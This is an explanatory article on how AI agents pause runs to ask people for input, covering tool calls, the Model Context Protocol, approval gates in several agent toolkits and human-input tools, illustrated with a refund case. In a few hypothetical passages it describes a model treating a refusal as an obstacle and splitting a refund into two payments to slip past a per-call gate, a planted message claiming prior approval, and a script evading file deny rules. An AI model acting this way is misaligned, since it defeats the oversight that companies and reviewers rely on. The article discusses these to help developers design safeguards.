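# How AI agents ask people for input during a run: tool calls, the Model Context Protocol and waiting for answers

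## How a run calls tools, and where a person comes in

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by choosing and calling software tools, such as a database search or a payment function. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final result. Many runs finish without anyone's help, but in others the agent lacks a fact that only a person has, or the next step needs a person's judgement or permission. Developers have built several ways to pause a run, ask a person for input and continue with the answer. These mechanisms differ mainly in which part of the system triggers the question, which largely determines what information the question can be based on.

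Suppose a customer writes to a company's support desk to ask for a $400 refund. An agent handles the request with two tools, one that finds a customer's accounts and one that issues refunds. The agent finds two accounts in the customer's name and can't tell from her message which one should get the money. Company policy also requires a person to approve any refund above $250. The agent therefore needs to find out which account is right and get approval for the refund, and it may have to ask different people. The customer knows which account she meant, and an employee with the order history could probably work it out, but only an employee with authority over refunds can approve the payment. The run goes wrong if the money reaches the wrong account, even with approval, or if nobody approved the refund.

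### The tool-calling loop

A language model can only produce text, as Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a survey of 22 such systems. The runtime, the program around the model, turns some of that text into action. It holds the code, network addresses and passwords that the tools need. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output that names a tool and gives its arguments, and the runtime carries it out. Two developer guides, Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, describe nearly the same cycle. For the refund, it runs as follows.

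1. The runtime sends the model the customer's message together with a description of each tool. The description contains the tool's name, a plain-language account of what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name `find_accounts`, and the customer's email address as the argument.
3. The runtime reads the call and runs the search.
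4. The runtime adds the result to the conversation and sends the model all of it again, including the descriptions, the original message and the call.
5. The model replies with another call, perhaps to `issue_refund`, and the cycle repeats. If it replies in ordinary text instead, the loop ends.

A single reply may contain several calls, so each call carries an identifier that its result must repeat. According to OpenAI's guide, tool descriptions count against the model's context limit (the amount of text it can take in at one time), and developers pay for them as input. The guide suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. A tool for consulting a person also uses some of the available context.

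Because the model only requests an action, the runtime can hold the call for someone to review before executing it. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own machines, and the operation has usually finished before the developer's program receives the response. A developer can decide whether to switch such a tool on, but usually cannot stop an individual call.

The model also receives only a tool's description and results, not the code behind it. It can therefore call a tool that shows an employee a question and returns the typed reply in the same way that it calls one that searches a database, so developers can add a person to a run without changing the loop.

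### Hosts, clients and servers

In the simplest arrangement, the developer writes both the runtime and the tools. Companies increasingly want agents to use tools that other people maintain, which requires a common format. Anthropic published one on 25 November 2024, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). It has since spread widely. The project's announcement of its latest revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits, though downloads are a loose measure of use.

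The specification's overview, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, here the company's support software. It contains the runtime, manages access to the model and enforces rules about consent. The host also contains one or more clients, each of which sends requests to exactly one server. A server offers tools and answers requests. It may be a small program on the same computer or a remote service that another company operates. In the refund case, the payment provider could operate one server and the maker of the customer database another.

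When the model chooses a server's tool, the client turns that choice into a request. The request below follows the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), but it uses invented customer data and omits the metadata that every real request must carry.

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_accounts",
    "arguments": { "email": "customer@example.com" }
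  }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text",
        "text": "2 accounts: A-1041 (personal), A-2277 (business)" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The number 2 links the reply to the request, and the line of text is what the model reads. The word "complete" means the server had everything it needed. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, a server can also return "input_required", which ends the call with a question. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. That revision made the protocol stateless, so every request contains what a server needs to interpret it, including a statement of whether the client can ask a user questions.

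### Who starts the question

In products that vendors label "copilots", users typically confirm actions one at a time. In Weber's survey, the newer label "agent" goes with longer runs in which the user sees only the outcome. A person takes part in such a run only where someone has provided for it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advises developers in its documentation to choose a pattern for pausing a run based on what introduces the pause and where it occurs. A question to a person can come from the runtime, the model, or the server behind a tool.

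An approval gate is a rule in the runtime that stops a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the developer marks which tools need approval. If the model calls a marked tool to cancel an order, for example, the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. The gate covers the whole run, including any agent that another agent calls as a tool. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that when a call inside the second agent needs approval, it surfaces in the outer run, where the developer can deal with it.

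A gate has exact but limited information: the tool's name, the arguments, and the developer's rules. In an example from Agno, which makes software for running agents, the program pauses a $500 refund, prints the tool's name and arguments, and waits for a confirmation or a rejection with a reason. For the $400 refund, a gate can determine that 400 exceeds 250 but not that account A-2277 is the wrong one, because a call with the wrong account is just as well formed. The rule doesn't use the conversation, but the host has it and can display it beside the request, which would give the reviewer a chance to catch the mistake.

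The model can send a person a question by calling a human-input tool, which returns what the person writes. Anthropic supplies one called AskUserQuestion. The same function in the developer's program receives both these calls and requests for approval, so the developer checks the tool's name to tell them apart. A question comes from the model, while an approval request arises because no earlier rule has allowed or denied a tool call.

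Of the three parties, the model has the most information about the task. Its context contains the customer's message, the search result with two accounts, and anything else found during the run. If the customer mentioned "my shop" two messages earlier, the model can connect that with the business account and may not need to ask anyone. But it has no access to the $250 rule unless someone put the rule into the instructions or a tool description, and the loop doesn't require it to ask. If it picks the first account on the list, the call is still valid and the runtime will execute it.

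Once a call reaches an MCP server, the server can ask the user a question through the client, which MCP calls elicitation. The MCP release notes list asking for a confirmation or a missing parameter as typical uses. The server has its own records, which may be better than anything in the model's context. For example, a payment provider's records can show which account paid for an order, or that one of the customer's accounts was closed last week. But the server has very little of the conversation, because under MCP's design principles servers receive only the context they need and the full history stays with the host. A server may therefore ask which account the customer meant when she has already told the agent, because the agent left it out of the arguments.

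Each of the refund's two gaps can therefore lead to a request from more than one place. The model or the server could ask about the account. A gate could ask for permission, as could the server if it enforces the limit itself, and a well-instructed model might ask for it unprompted. All of these requests could occur in one run, so an employee could approve the refund in the support software and then receive a second request for confirmation from the payment provider. Each request would be reasonable given the information its sender had.

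MCP makes recommendations on only one of these points. Its page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation of operations. The page uses the word "SHOULD", which in a technical standard means a strong recommendation that allows exceptions. It recommends in the same terms that the client show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, which for the refund would be the account and the amount. Developers decide how to design the interface.

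### How a person differs from other tools

Programmers can conveniently treat a person as one more tool in the loop, but the two have little in common beyond the format of the exchange.

The most obvious difference is how long an answer takes. A database usually answers in well under a second, while a supervisor may be in a meeting or on leave. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should set timeouts for tool calls, but if the timeout is suited to a database, a call that needs the supervisor's answer will be recorded as failed when the supervisor is at lunch. The connection is also more likely to break during a long wait. If it breaks during a request sent over the web, the client must send it again as a new request with a new identifier, according to the protocol's *Key Changes*.

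A request is safe to send twice if the operation is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Looking up the customer's accounts is idempotent, but issuing the refund twice pays out $800 unless the tool has been built to prevent this. The repeat has a new identifier and looks like a fresh request, so the server has to recognise the refund by something else, such as a reference number among the arguments. Even when nothing goes wrong, asking a person a question involves a repeat, because the client answers the server by sending the original call again. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points this out, and reports guidance from the US National Security Agency of May 2026 that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". Whoever writes the refund tool therefore has to make it safe to repeat.

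People may also refuse a tool call, and the model should not try to get around a refusal as it would a tool failure. Model Context Protocol recommends passing tool failures to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. If the runtime reports "refund not approved" in the same way as "invalid date", the model may treat it as another obstacle and issue two refunds of $200, each of which passes a gate that checks calls one at a time. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a server's question: accept, decline and cancel. Cancelling includes closing the window without making a choice. Servers must be able to handle all three, and the difference between declining and cancelling matters because a supervisor who closes the window has not yet decided on the refund.

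People also vary in how much they delegate to an assistant. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues had 73 undergraduates carry out 16 small tasks, such as editing a post or deleting a user, in a web application built for the study. Two of the three groups could hand tasks to an assistant connected through MCP. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variance in how much participants used the assistant. The researchers found no significant link between delegation and the type of operation, even though deleting a record is riskier than reading one. The experiment did not test how people answer an assistant's questions, so it bears on the refund only indirectly, but it gives some reason to doubt that a design tuned to the average user will suit most users.

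A person's answer can also be wrong in ways that no format catches. A schema can restrict the reply to A-1041 or A-2277, but it can't check whether the employee read the order history or just clicked the first option. Attention is limited, so an employee who has confirmed forty refunds since the morning may be less accurate than at the start of the day, while a database answers its thousandth query as accurately as its first. Every question an agent asks uses some of the attention that the most important questions need. Developers can avoid some questions altogether. OpenAI advises them not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already has. In its refund example, if the customer has already picked the order from a menu, the code can supply the order number and the model doesn't have to guess it.

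Better software design on the agent's side cannot supply permission. A model choosing between two accounts may guess correctly, or another tool might identify the right one from the payment records, but neither can replace a person's approval. If policy requires a person's consent for refunds above $250, a $400 refund without that consent is unauthorised even if every detail is correct. The consent must also come from someone entitled to give it. A customer cannot authorise her own refund by clicking "approve", so a system that asks for permission must establish who is answering as well as what the answer is. For questions that come from servers, the Model Context Protocol therefore requires the server to tie each request to a particular user's identity. The company must keep its own record of whether that user has the authority to approve a refund.

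## The case for a person approving actions before they run

Supporters of approval gates argue that code outside the model should hold consequential actions until a person agrees, whatever the model outputs, because a model can make mistakes and other people can mislead it. If a company instead writes its $250 limit into the agent's instructions and relies on the model to request approval, the model may fail to apply the limit in a long conversation. A message claiming that a manager has already approved the refund might also lead it to pay, because the model receives instructions, customer messages and tool results as text in a single context.

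OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, recommends approval before side effects, which are changes that code makes outside itself, such as cancelling an order or editing a file. Looking up the customer's accounts changes nothing, so that call would normally run without approval. OpenAI's automatic input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a support agent hands the refund to a second agent that handles payments, both checks may miss the payment call. The guide therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

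### What the protocol and European law ask for

The Model Context Protocol lets models choose and call tools automatically. It recommends that a person be able to refuse a call but doesn't specify how, so an application could arguably comply with a button that cancels calls as they start. The protocol also explains that displaying a tool's inputs before the call may help the user notice private data about to leave, whether by accident or through an attack. Under its stricter key principles, users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Taken literally, that would require consent even for looking up the customer's accounts.

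A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If an approval gate let through every tool annotated as harmless, the company operating the server would decide which of its own tools needed approval.

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Having a person approve actions before they run is one way to provide oversight, and a control that stops a running system is another. The article does not require approval before each action.

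The duty does not apply yet. An amendment moved the date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the duty applies from 2 August 2028. Annex III systems that reach the EU market before 2 December 2027 need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it would include an agent that screened job applicants but probably not a refund agent.

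### A gate, step by step

Suppose the model calls `issue_refund` with account A-2277 and an amount of 400. A typical gate handles the call as follows.

1. The runtime matches the call against the developer's rules. A deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it run. Here an ask rule covers refunds above $250.
2. The runtime saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which the run can resume. It includes the conversation so far and the pending call.
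3. The application shows a reviewer the tool's name and the proposed arguments, preferably with the customer's message beside them.
4. The reviewer approves the call, edits its arguments or rejects it.
5. The runtime loads the checkpoint and resumes the same run. If the reviewer approved, it now issues the refund.
6. If the reviewer refused, the runtime tells the model so in place of the tool's normal result, and the model decides what to do next.

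The order of the rules in the first step matters. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, checks a call in up to six stages. It runs any hooks, which are pieces of the developer's own code, and then checks the deny rules, the ask rules, the session's permission mode and the allow rules. If none of these settles the call, the SDK passes it to a callback, a function in the developer's program that can ask a person to decide. Anthropic explains that a matching deny rule blocks a call even if a hook has approved it. One permission mode approves nearly every call that reaches that stage, and another denies any call that would otherwise prompt a person, which suits an agent that runs with nobody present.

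This arrangement makes it easy to write an approval check that never runs. A developer might put the $250 check in the callback and also add the refund tool to the list of allowed tools. The allow rule would then approve every refund before the callback could run. Anthropic's TypeScript kit prints a warning about such configurations, but not about allow rules in settings files. Anthropic recommends using a hook to check calls that are approved automatically.

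Editing in step 4 can save a round of conversation, because a supervisor who knows that the customer is owed only $300 can correct the amount herself. But an edit can invalidate an approval that someone else has already given. If a finance manager has approved $400 for A-2277 and an operator changes the account while resuming the run, the manager's approval no longer covers the payment. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph toolkit, therefore advises developers who use an outside system for approvals to submit a changed request as a new one.

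Anthropic advises developers to send the reason with a denial, because the model reads it and may adjust its approach. For example, if the reason is "Wrong account, ask the customer which one she used", the model can ask her before it tries again.

The reviewer may also never answer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to make the system "fail closed", meaning an action stays blocked if the review times out. Temporal makes software that lets long-running programs continue despite failures. Its example *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels the action when the time limit expires, and logs every decision so that a company can later check who approved a refund.

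### How three toolkits differ

LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Claude Agent SDK can all pause a run for approval, but they do so at different points. In LangGraph, the developer can call `interrupt()` anywhere in a node, which is one step in the agent's graph, or inside a tool. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the developer sets the approval requirement on the tool, either for every call or only for calls where a function of the arguments returns true. The Claude Agent SDK uses a callback, which receives the tool calls that earlier stages have sent to it or left undecided.

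| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pauses the run | `interrupt()` in the developer's code | An approval setting on the tool | The callback, after rules and modes |
| What a reviewer can do | Whatever the developer's code accepts, including edits | Approve or reject, once or for the rest of the run | Approve, edit, approve and remember, or reject with a message |
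| During the wait | A checkpoint holds the state | The application can store the state | The process waits, unless a hook defers the call |
| On resuming | The node starts again from its beginning | The run continues from the interrupted point | The callback returns, or the saved session resumes |

Some of these options extend an approval beyond the call under review. In OpenAI's kit, a reviewer can approve a tool for the rest of the run. If the reviewer did this for the $400 refund, the agent could then issue another for any amount without asking. When an agent operates a computer, one approval can also cover a sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. OpenAI tells developers to handle the whole sequence when they build the approval screen, since a reviewer who sees only the first action cannot judge the rest.

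Saved state can contain the application's data, so OpenAI warns developers against accidentally leaving passwords in it. If the company running the agent updates it while a refund is waiting, the new code may not work with the old state. OpenAI currently advises keeping two versions of the kit installed, storing a version number with each paused run and resuming the run with the matching code.

### How an approved run can act twice

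LangGraph does not resume from the line where the code paused. It restarts the whole node from the beginning, and when execution reaches the interrupt again, it supplies the reviewer's answer. Any code before the interrupt therefore runs a second time. Suppose the developer also wants to send the customer a $20 voucher as an apology and writes the refund step like this:

```python
def refund_step(state):
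    send_voucher(state["customer"], 20)
    decision = interrupt("Refund $400 to A-2277?")
    if decision == "approve":
        issue_refund("A-2277", 400)
```

The first execution sends a voucher and pauses. When the supervisor approves, the function starts again, sends another voucher, receives her answer and issues the refund. The customer now has $40 in vouchers. If the node also paused for the finance department, it would start three times and send $60 in vouchers. With *n* pauses in a node, the code before the first pause runs *n* + 1 times. Payments there would repeat too, so if the node paid $250 immediately and then paused for approval of the remaining $150, the customer would receive $650 instead of $400.

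The repetition is more dangerous when the node also calls the model. The model may not give the same output twice, so it might propose account A-2277 the first time and A-1041 after the restart. If the code then pays A-1041, the supervisor's approval releases a refund she never saw.

The simplest remedy is to move side effects below the interrupt, so that the voucher goes out only after the decision. Another is to put the voucher in its own node. LangGraph saves the result when that node finishes, and the restart affects only the node containing the pause. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer calls splitting nodes "ceremony forced by the runtime" and asks for a supported way to detect a resume. The developer had found an internal flag, but it also switches on when LangGraph retries a failed step.

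Neither remedy fully protects the refund. If the node pays the $400 and fails before it completes, a retry can pay again, even though the payment comes after the approval. LangChain recommends making such operations idempotent or removing duplicates in the outside system. A reference number on the refund would allow either.

After a long wait, the facts behind the approval may have changed. LangChain advises reading prices, stock or policies again before acting. For the refund, the code should check that the account is still open and that nobody has already refunded the order.

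OpenAI's kit pauses for approval before the tool's function starts, so the pause won't cause a second voucher if the developer sends the voucher inside the refund tool. With Anthropic's callback, the process can stay in memory while it waits, so the kit doesn't need to replay any code. A retry after a partial failure can still repeat a payment in either kit, so the reference number remains useful.

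### An earlier version for crowd workers

Programmers faced these problems before language-model agents existed. In 2009 Little, Chilton and colleagues presented *TurKit*, a toolkit for programs that send small paid tasks to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. A program might ask one worker to improve a paragraph and others to vote on the change, and each answer could take minutes or longer. The researchers wanted to write such programs as ordinary code, in which asking a person looks like calling a function.

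*TurKit* (2010), the second paper by Little, Chilton and colleagues, calls the technique "crash-and-rerun". A script runs until it needs an answer that no worker has given yet, then deliberately crashes, and TurKit later runs it again from the beginning. Repeating local calculations costs almost nothing, but posting the same task twice costs money, so the programmer wraps expensive operations in a function called `once`. The first time an operation succeeds, `once` stores the result in a database, and later runs use that result instead of repeating the operation. Sending the voucher through such a function would fix the refund step, except when the program fails after sending the voucher but before recording it.

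Little and colleagues measured how long this rerunning took on 20 scripts, which had paid workers $364.85 for 29,731 pieces of work. The largest took 10.6 seconds to rerun, less time than 99% of one-cent tasks took to get their first answer, so the overhead hardly mattered. The design suits agents less well, because calls to a model cost money and can give different results each time. A loop that never ends also has to replay an ever longer history, and the researchers recognised that the replay would eventually take longer than waiting for a person.

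TurKit matches stored results to operations mainly by their order, so swapping two similar operations can swap their results. LangGraph also matches answers to interrupts by order. In the refund example, suppose a node asks which account to use only if the customer has two, and then asks for approval. An employee answers the first question, but one of the accounts closes during the pause. When the node restarts, the code finds a single account, skips the first question and uses the employee's answer for the approval question. If the code accepts any non-empty answer as a yes, it treats the choice of account as approval. LangChain tells developers not to skip interrupts conditionally within a node.

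The researchers stored a history of results instead of a snapshot of the running program so they could correct scripts between runs. A snapshot would contain the old code, so a programmer could not reuse it after changing the script. OpenAI's advice to keep old versions installed addresses much the same problem.

### What a gate misses

A gate that checks each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several calls, such as a refund split into two payments of $200. A developer who anticipates this can write the approval rule as a function that adds up recent refunds to the same customer. Combinations of different tools are harder to cover. An agent might look up a customer's order history and then include it in a message to another company. Each call looks routine, and the reviewer catches the leak only by reading the message and realising that the recipient should not have the data.

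Rules also miss some actions. In an example from Anthropic, a rule that denies writing to a folder called `secrets` blocks Claude's file tools and common shell commands, but a script that Claude runs can still open and change files there. Stopping the script requires restrictions in the operating system. The same problem could arise with refunds if the agent could run a script that contacted the payment provider directly, because the gate would check only the command that started the script.

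Reviewing a plan before any action runs can help a person judge combinations of calls. In the Claude Agent SDK's plan mode, the agent explores the material and proposes its steps before acting, so a reviewer can consider them together. The agent may still depart from the plan later, so developers would want to keep requiring approval for the most serious actions.

A gate is least useful when the agent lacks a fact and doesn't detect that it's missing. Suppose the customer paid for the order from a third account, under an old email address. The agent's search finds only the other two accounts, and the model confidently picks one. The supervisor sees the correct amount and an existing account in the customer's name, so she has no reason to look for another, especially after approving dozens of similar requests. She could correct the account only if she already knew about the old address. A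 $90 refund wouldn't need her approval at all. The customer knows about the third account, but the gate doesn't send questions to customers, so someone would have to ask the customer before the agent proposed a payment.

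## The case for letting the agent consult people as tools

A human-input tool lets the agent ask the customer that question itself. Developers who favour this design argue that the model should consult a person as it would a search engine, whenever the next step depends on something it lacks. They reason that the model has more information about the task than a gate or a tool's server does.

In *Ask-human-mcp*, echollama, the maker of one such tool, reports that coding agents kept inventing network addresses for services that never existed, and that their confident assumptions led to hours of debugging. The tool gives an unsure agent "an escape hatch". An early mistake also affects later steps, because the agent builds on it. If the refund agent picks the wrong account, it may then write the customer a confirmation and close the case, and an employee has to undo all of it. Answering one question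 at the start would have taken the customer a few seconds.

The idea goes back to the first agent toolkits. An early LangChain tool printed the model's question in a terminal and returned whatever the person typed. AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, represented the person as a "user proxy", an agent that could pass messages to them and reply with their answer.

### A definition, a call and a result

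The refund agent's developer could define a human-input tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "ask_person",
  "description": "Ask for a fact or judgement that no other tool can supply. Never use this to get approval for a refund.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "recipient": { "type": "string",
                     "enum": ["customer", "support_staff"] },
      "question": { "type": "string" },
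      "options": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" },
                   "minItems": 2, "maxItems": 4 },
      "context": { "type": "string",
                   "description": "What the person needs to know to answer" },
      "urgency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["low", "normal", "high"] },
      "deadline_minutes": { "type": "integer",
                            "minimum": 5, "maximum": 1440 },
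      "default_if_unanswered": { "type": "string",
                                 "enum": ["hold_refund", "hand_to_staff"] }
    },
    "required": ["recipient", "question", "context",
                 "deadline_minutes", "default_if_unanswered"]
  }
}
```

The context field gives background to the person answering, who may not have followed the run. The urgency field helps the application choose between sending a phone notification and adding the question to a queue. The default takes effect if nobody replies. The developer has limited it to two outcomes that move no money, so the model cannot propose paying the first account on the list as the default. The runtime should apply the default, since a model may overlook an instruction to do so.

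After finding two accounts, the model calls the tool:

```json
{
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "ask_person",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "customer",
    "question": "Which account did you use to pay for this order?",
    "options": ["A-1041 (personal)", "A-2277 (business)"],
    "context": "We found two accounts in your name and want to refund the right one.",
    "urgency": "normal",
    "deadline_minutes": 60,
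    "default_if_unanswered": "hand_to_staff"
  }
}
```

The application shows her the two options and a box for typing something else. She types, and the runtime returns:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "status": "answered",
  "answered_by": "customer",
  "answer": "Neither. I paid from an account under my old email address."
}
```

Neither option was right, so a form with only two buttons would have forced her to pick a wrong account or give up. The agent can now look for the third account, which the supervisor at the gate had no reason to suspect existed. It still has to confirm from the company's records that the account is hers and was used to pay for the order. If the hour had passed without a reply, the status would have been "no_answer" and the case would have gone to an employee.

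### Question tools built into agents

A model can also ask questions in ordinary text, as chatbots do, but Anthropic found that answering them took users longer than it should. *Seeing like an agent* describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, arrived at a separate tool for questions, AskUserQuestion, after two other designs failed. The team first added a list of questions to the tool Claude uses to submit a finished plan. This confused Claude, because the user's answers might contradict the plan it was submitting. The team then told Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format, which a program would turn into a form, but Claude sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. AskUserQuestion solved both problems, because Claude could call it before it had a plan and the tool's schema fixed the format. Anthropic judged the result by reading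 outputs and gives no measurements.

Other companies have since built similar tools. Spring (2026), which maintains a toolkit for Java programs, ported AskUserQuestion so developers can use it with models from OpenAI, Google and others. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists a request that asks the user of its coding agent one to three short questions, but marks it as experimental, so applications have to opt in. Google's *Ask User Tool* documents a similar tool in Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal. OpenClaw's *Ask user* documents one for an agent that people can also use through chat services such as Telegram and Slack.

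| | AskUserQuestion in Claude | `ask_user` in Gemini CLI | `ask_user` in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in one call | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Form of answer | 2 to 4 options; the developer can add free text | Options, free text or yes/no | 2 to 4 options, always with free text |
| What links an answer to its question | The question's text | Its position in the list | An identifier |
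| If nobody answers | The run keeps waiting | The run waits until the user answers or dismisses the question | The call ends after 15 minutes, unless the agent sets another limit |

None of the three has a field for urgency or for a default answer. They suit a programmer who is at the screen watching the agent. OpenClaw does let the agent set a deadline, from 30 seconds to an hour. If nobody answers in time, the tool returns "no_answer" and the agent continues on its best judgement. That works for choosing a prototype's database, because a programmer can change it the next day, but with the refund the agent would be paying an account it had guessed.

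The tool's description largely determines how often the model asks, because the model has little else to go on. LangChain's current description, *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, tells the model to ask when it needs "clarification or input before proceeding". OpenClaw's agent, by contrast, should ask only when it is blocked on a decision that belongs to the user, and not about anything it can work out from the request, the code or a sensible default. It must also put its recommended option first and label it "(Recommended)". This saves time when the recommendation is good, but a hurried user may accept a poor one without reading the other options.

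Vendors disagree about whether agents should use these tools to ask for permission. OpenClaw tells the agent not to ask for permission to proceed or for confirmation of its own plan. Docker's *User Prompt Tool* recommends the tool for confirming destructive or important actions, and in one of Google's examples, the question is whether to deploy an application now. OpenClaw's rule seems safer for an action like the refund. Confirmation through a tool happens only if the model calls the tool, and even then the question may go to the customer, who can't authorise her own refund.

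### Sending the question to a chat or a queue

Built-in question tools reach whoever is using the application. To reach someone else, developers have written MCP servers with a tool that forwards a question to wherever that person will see it. The model still decides whether to call the tool and writes the question, and the server only relays it.

The simplest of these servers use a file or a chat. Echollama's writes the question into a text file in the project folder, marks the answer as pending and lets the agent continue when someone fills it in. According to its documentation, masonyarbrough's *ask-human-mcp*, the server allows up to 100 open questions and gives the agent a second tool for listing them. *ask-a-human*, listed on Pkg Stats, posts Claude Code's question on Discord or Slack, and the user replies in a thread. bagtoad's *gh-ask* posts the question as an issue (a kind of discussion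 page) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The user gets a notification on their phone, and their comment becomes the tool's result. By default, *gh-ask* waits an hour for a reply.

trtd56's *Human-in-the-Loop Slack MCP Server* describes itself as a bridge between AI systems and human experts. Its setup command takes the identifier of a single Slack user, so the expert is whoever the installer named. If the refund agent used it, a question about a payment and a question about company policy would go to the same person, however little they knew about either.

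Companies with several reviewers need a queue. gotoHuman sells one as a service, with an inbox where reviewers find requests from agents. Its MCP tool lets the agent assign a review to specific people by email address, but the call returns only a link to the review, without waiting for the answer. When the reviewer answers, gotoHuman sends the response to a web address the developer has chosen, and the developer's program has to resume the agent. If that program is down, gotoHuman tries again, making up to seven attempts in all.

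For each completed review, the queue also records who answered, when, what values the agent proposed and what values the reviewer approved, which would be harder to get from a chat message. A company could use this record to check whether the person who answered had authority over refunds, and to count how often reviewers change anything. If employees accept the agent's suggested account 300 times in a row, either the agent no longer needs to ask or the employees have stopped checking, and the company could find out which by examining a sample of those refunds.

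### Hiring strangers

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in 2026, extends the idea to people the agent's owner has never met. Agents use it to hire people for work that software cannot do, such as making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, describes the aim as turning humans into the "endpoints" that programs call, according to *RentAHuman*, a page on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator. RentHuman, a similar service in Russia, has an MCP server that lets an agent post a task, choose among the people who apply and review the result. Workers receive their pay in cryptocurrency. Here the model can decide what to ask for and whether the work is good enough, whereas TurKit's scripts posted tasks on Mechanical Turk that a programmer had designed.

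JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary arguing that the law is not ready for such hiring, reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by the platform's own count. Sign-ups show how many people are curious or want work, but not how often agents hire them. Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month. Company revenue isn't the same as workers' earnings, but this figure doesn't suggest much hiring at that stage.

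Through a marketplace, an agent can hire a stranger to look at something or do a physical task, but this meets few of the agent's needs in office work. A stranger could photograph a shop front to check that a customer's business exists, but wouldn't know which account paid for the order, couldn't approve the refund, and shouldn't see the customer's records.

### The Human Tool study

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people get better results when an agent leads the work and calls on them when it needs them. They started from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI working together tend to do better when the people alone outperform the AI, and often do worse when the AI alone outperforms the people. Tang and colleagues suspected that the people were losing time and accuracy on coordinating the work, so they gave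 that job to the agent.

Their system describes each person to the model in three respects:

- **Capabilities** are what the person can do that AI finds difficult, such as judging, inventing or acting in the physical world.
- **Information** is what the person knows, including expertise, private facts and preferences.
- **Authority** covers the decisions that need the person's approval and the data that the person lets the AI use.

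The distinction fits the refund well, because a model with profiles of the customer and the supervisor could send each question to the right person.

In the study, each participant's profile came from an eight-question form about themselves. The system instructs the model to break the task into steps and assign each one to the AI or the user. A step goes to the user if it needs, for example, a private fact, a preference or an authorisation. The model is also told to introduce the task, ask progressively deeper questions, encourage the user and use emoji in moderation. The researchers call the design "MCP-style", but they built it with LangGraph and put the profiles into the model's prompt, so the study tests the idea of describing people as tools more than it tests the protocol.

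Of the 32 participants, 16 planned trips and 16 wrote story outlines. Each did two 15-minute runs, one with the Human Tool system and one in which the participant led and used the AI as a tool. The researchers balanced the order of the runs. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same interface, travel or writing tools, and limits on time and turns. One travel task was to plan a three-day trip for four people from Las Vegas to Santa Maria on $3,700. Scripts checked whether the travel plans met constraints such as the budget and valid flight numbers. A language model scored the stories, and 20 human raters compared them in pairs.

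| | Agent leads and asks | Participant leads | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-plan accuracy (%) | 86.72 | 72.66 | .003 |
| Story quality (model's score) | 68.38 | 58.56 | .006 |
| Story win rate (human raters) | 0.611 | 0.371 | .003 |
| Mental effort, story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 | .016 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good. Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = .080). According to its logs, the system mostly consulted participants on real choices, such as preferences between options, and seldom for routine confirmations.

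These differences are large, but it is hard to say how much of them came from asking. The two versions also differed in who organised the work, and participants themselves credited the gains to clear steps and guidance. The differences in travel scores may also have had other causes, since participants were not the only source of valid flight numbers, and even the preferences for food and lodging came from the task description. An agent that planned in the same careful steps but asked nothing might have scored nearly as well. A third group working with such an agent would have tested this.

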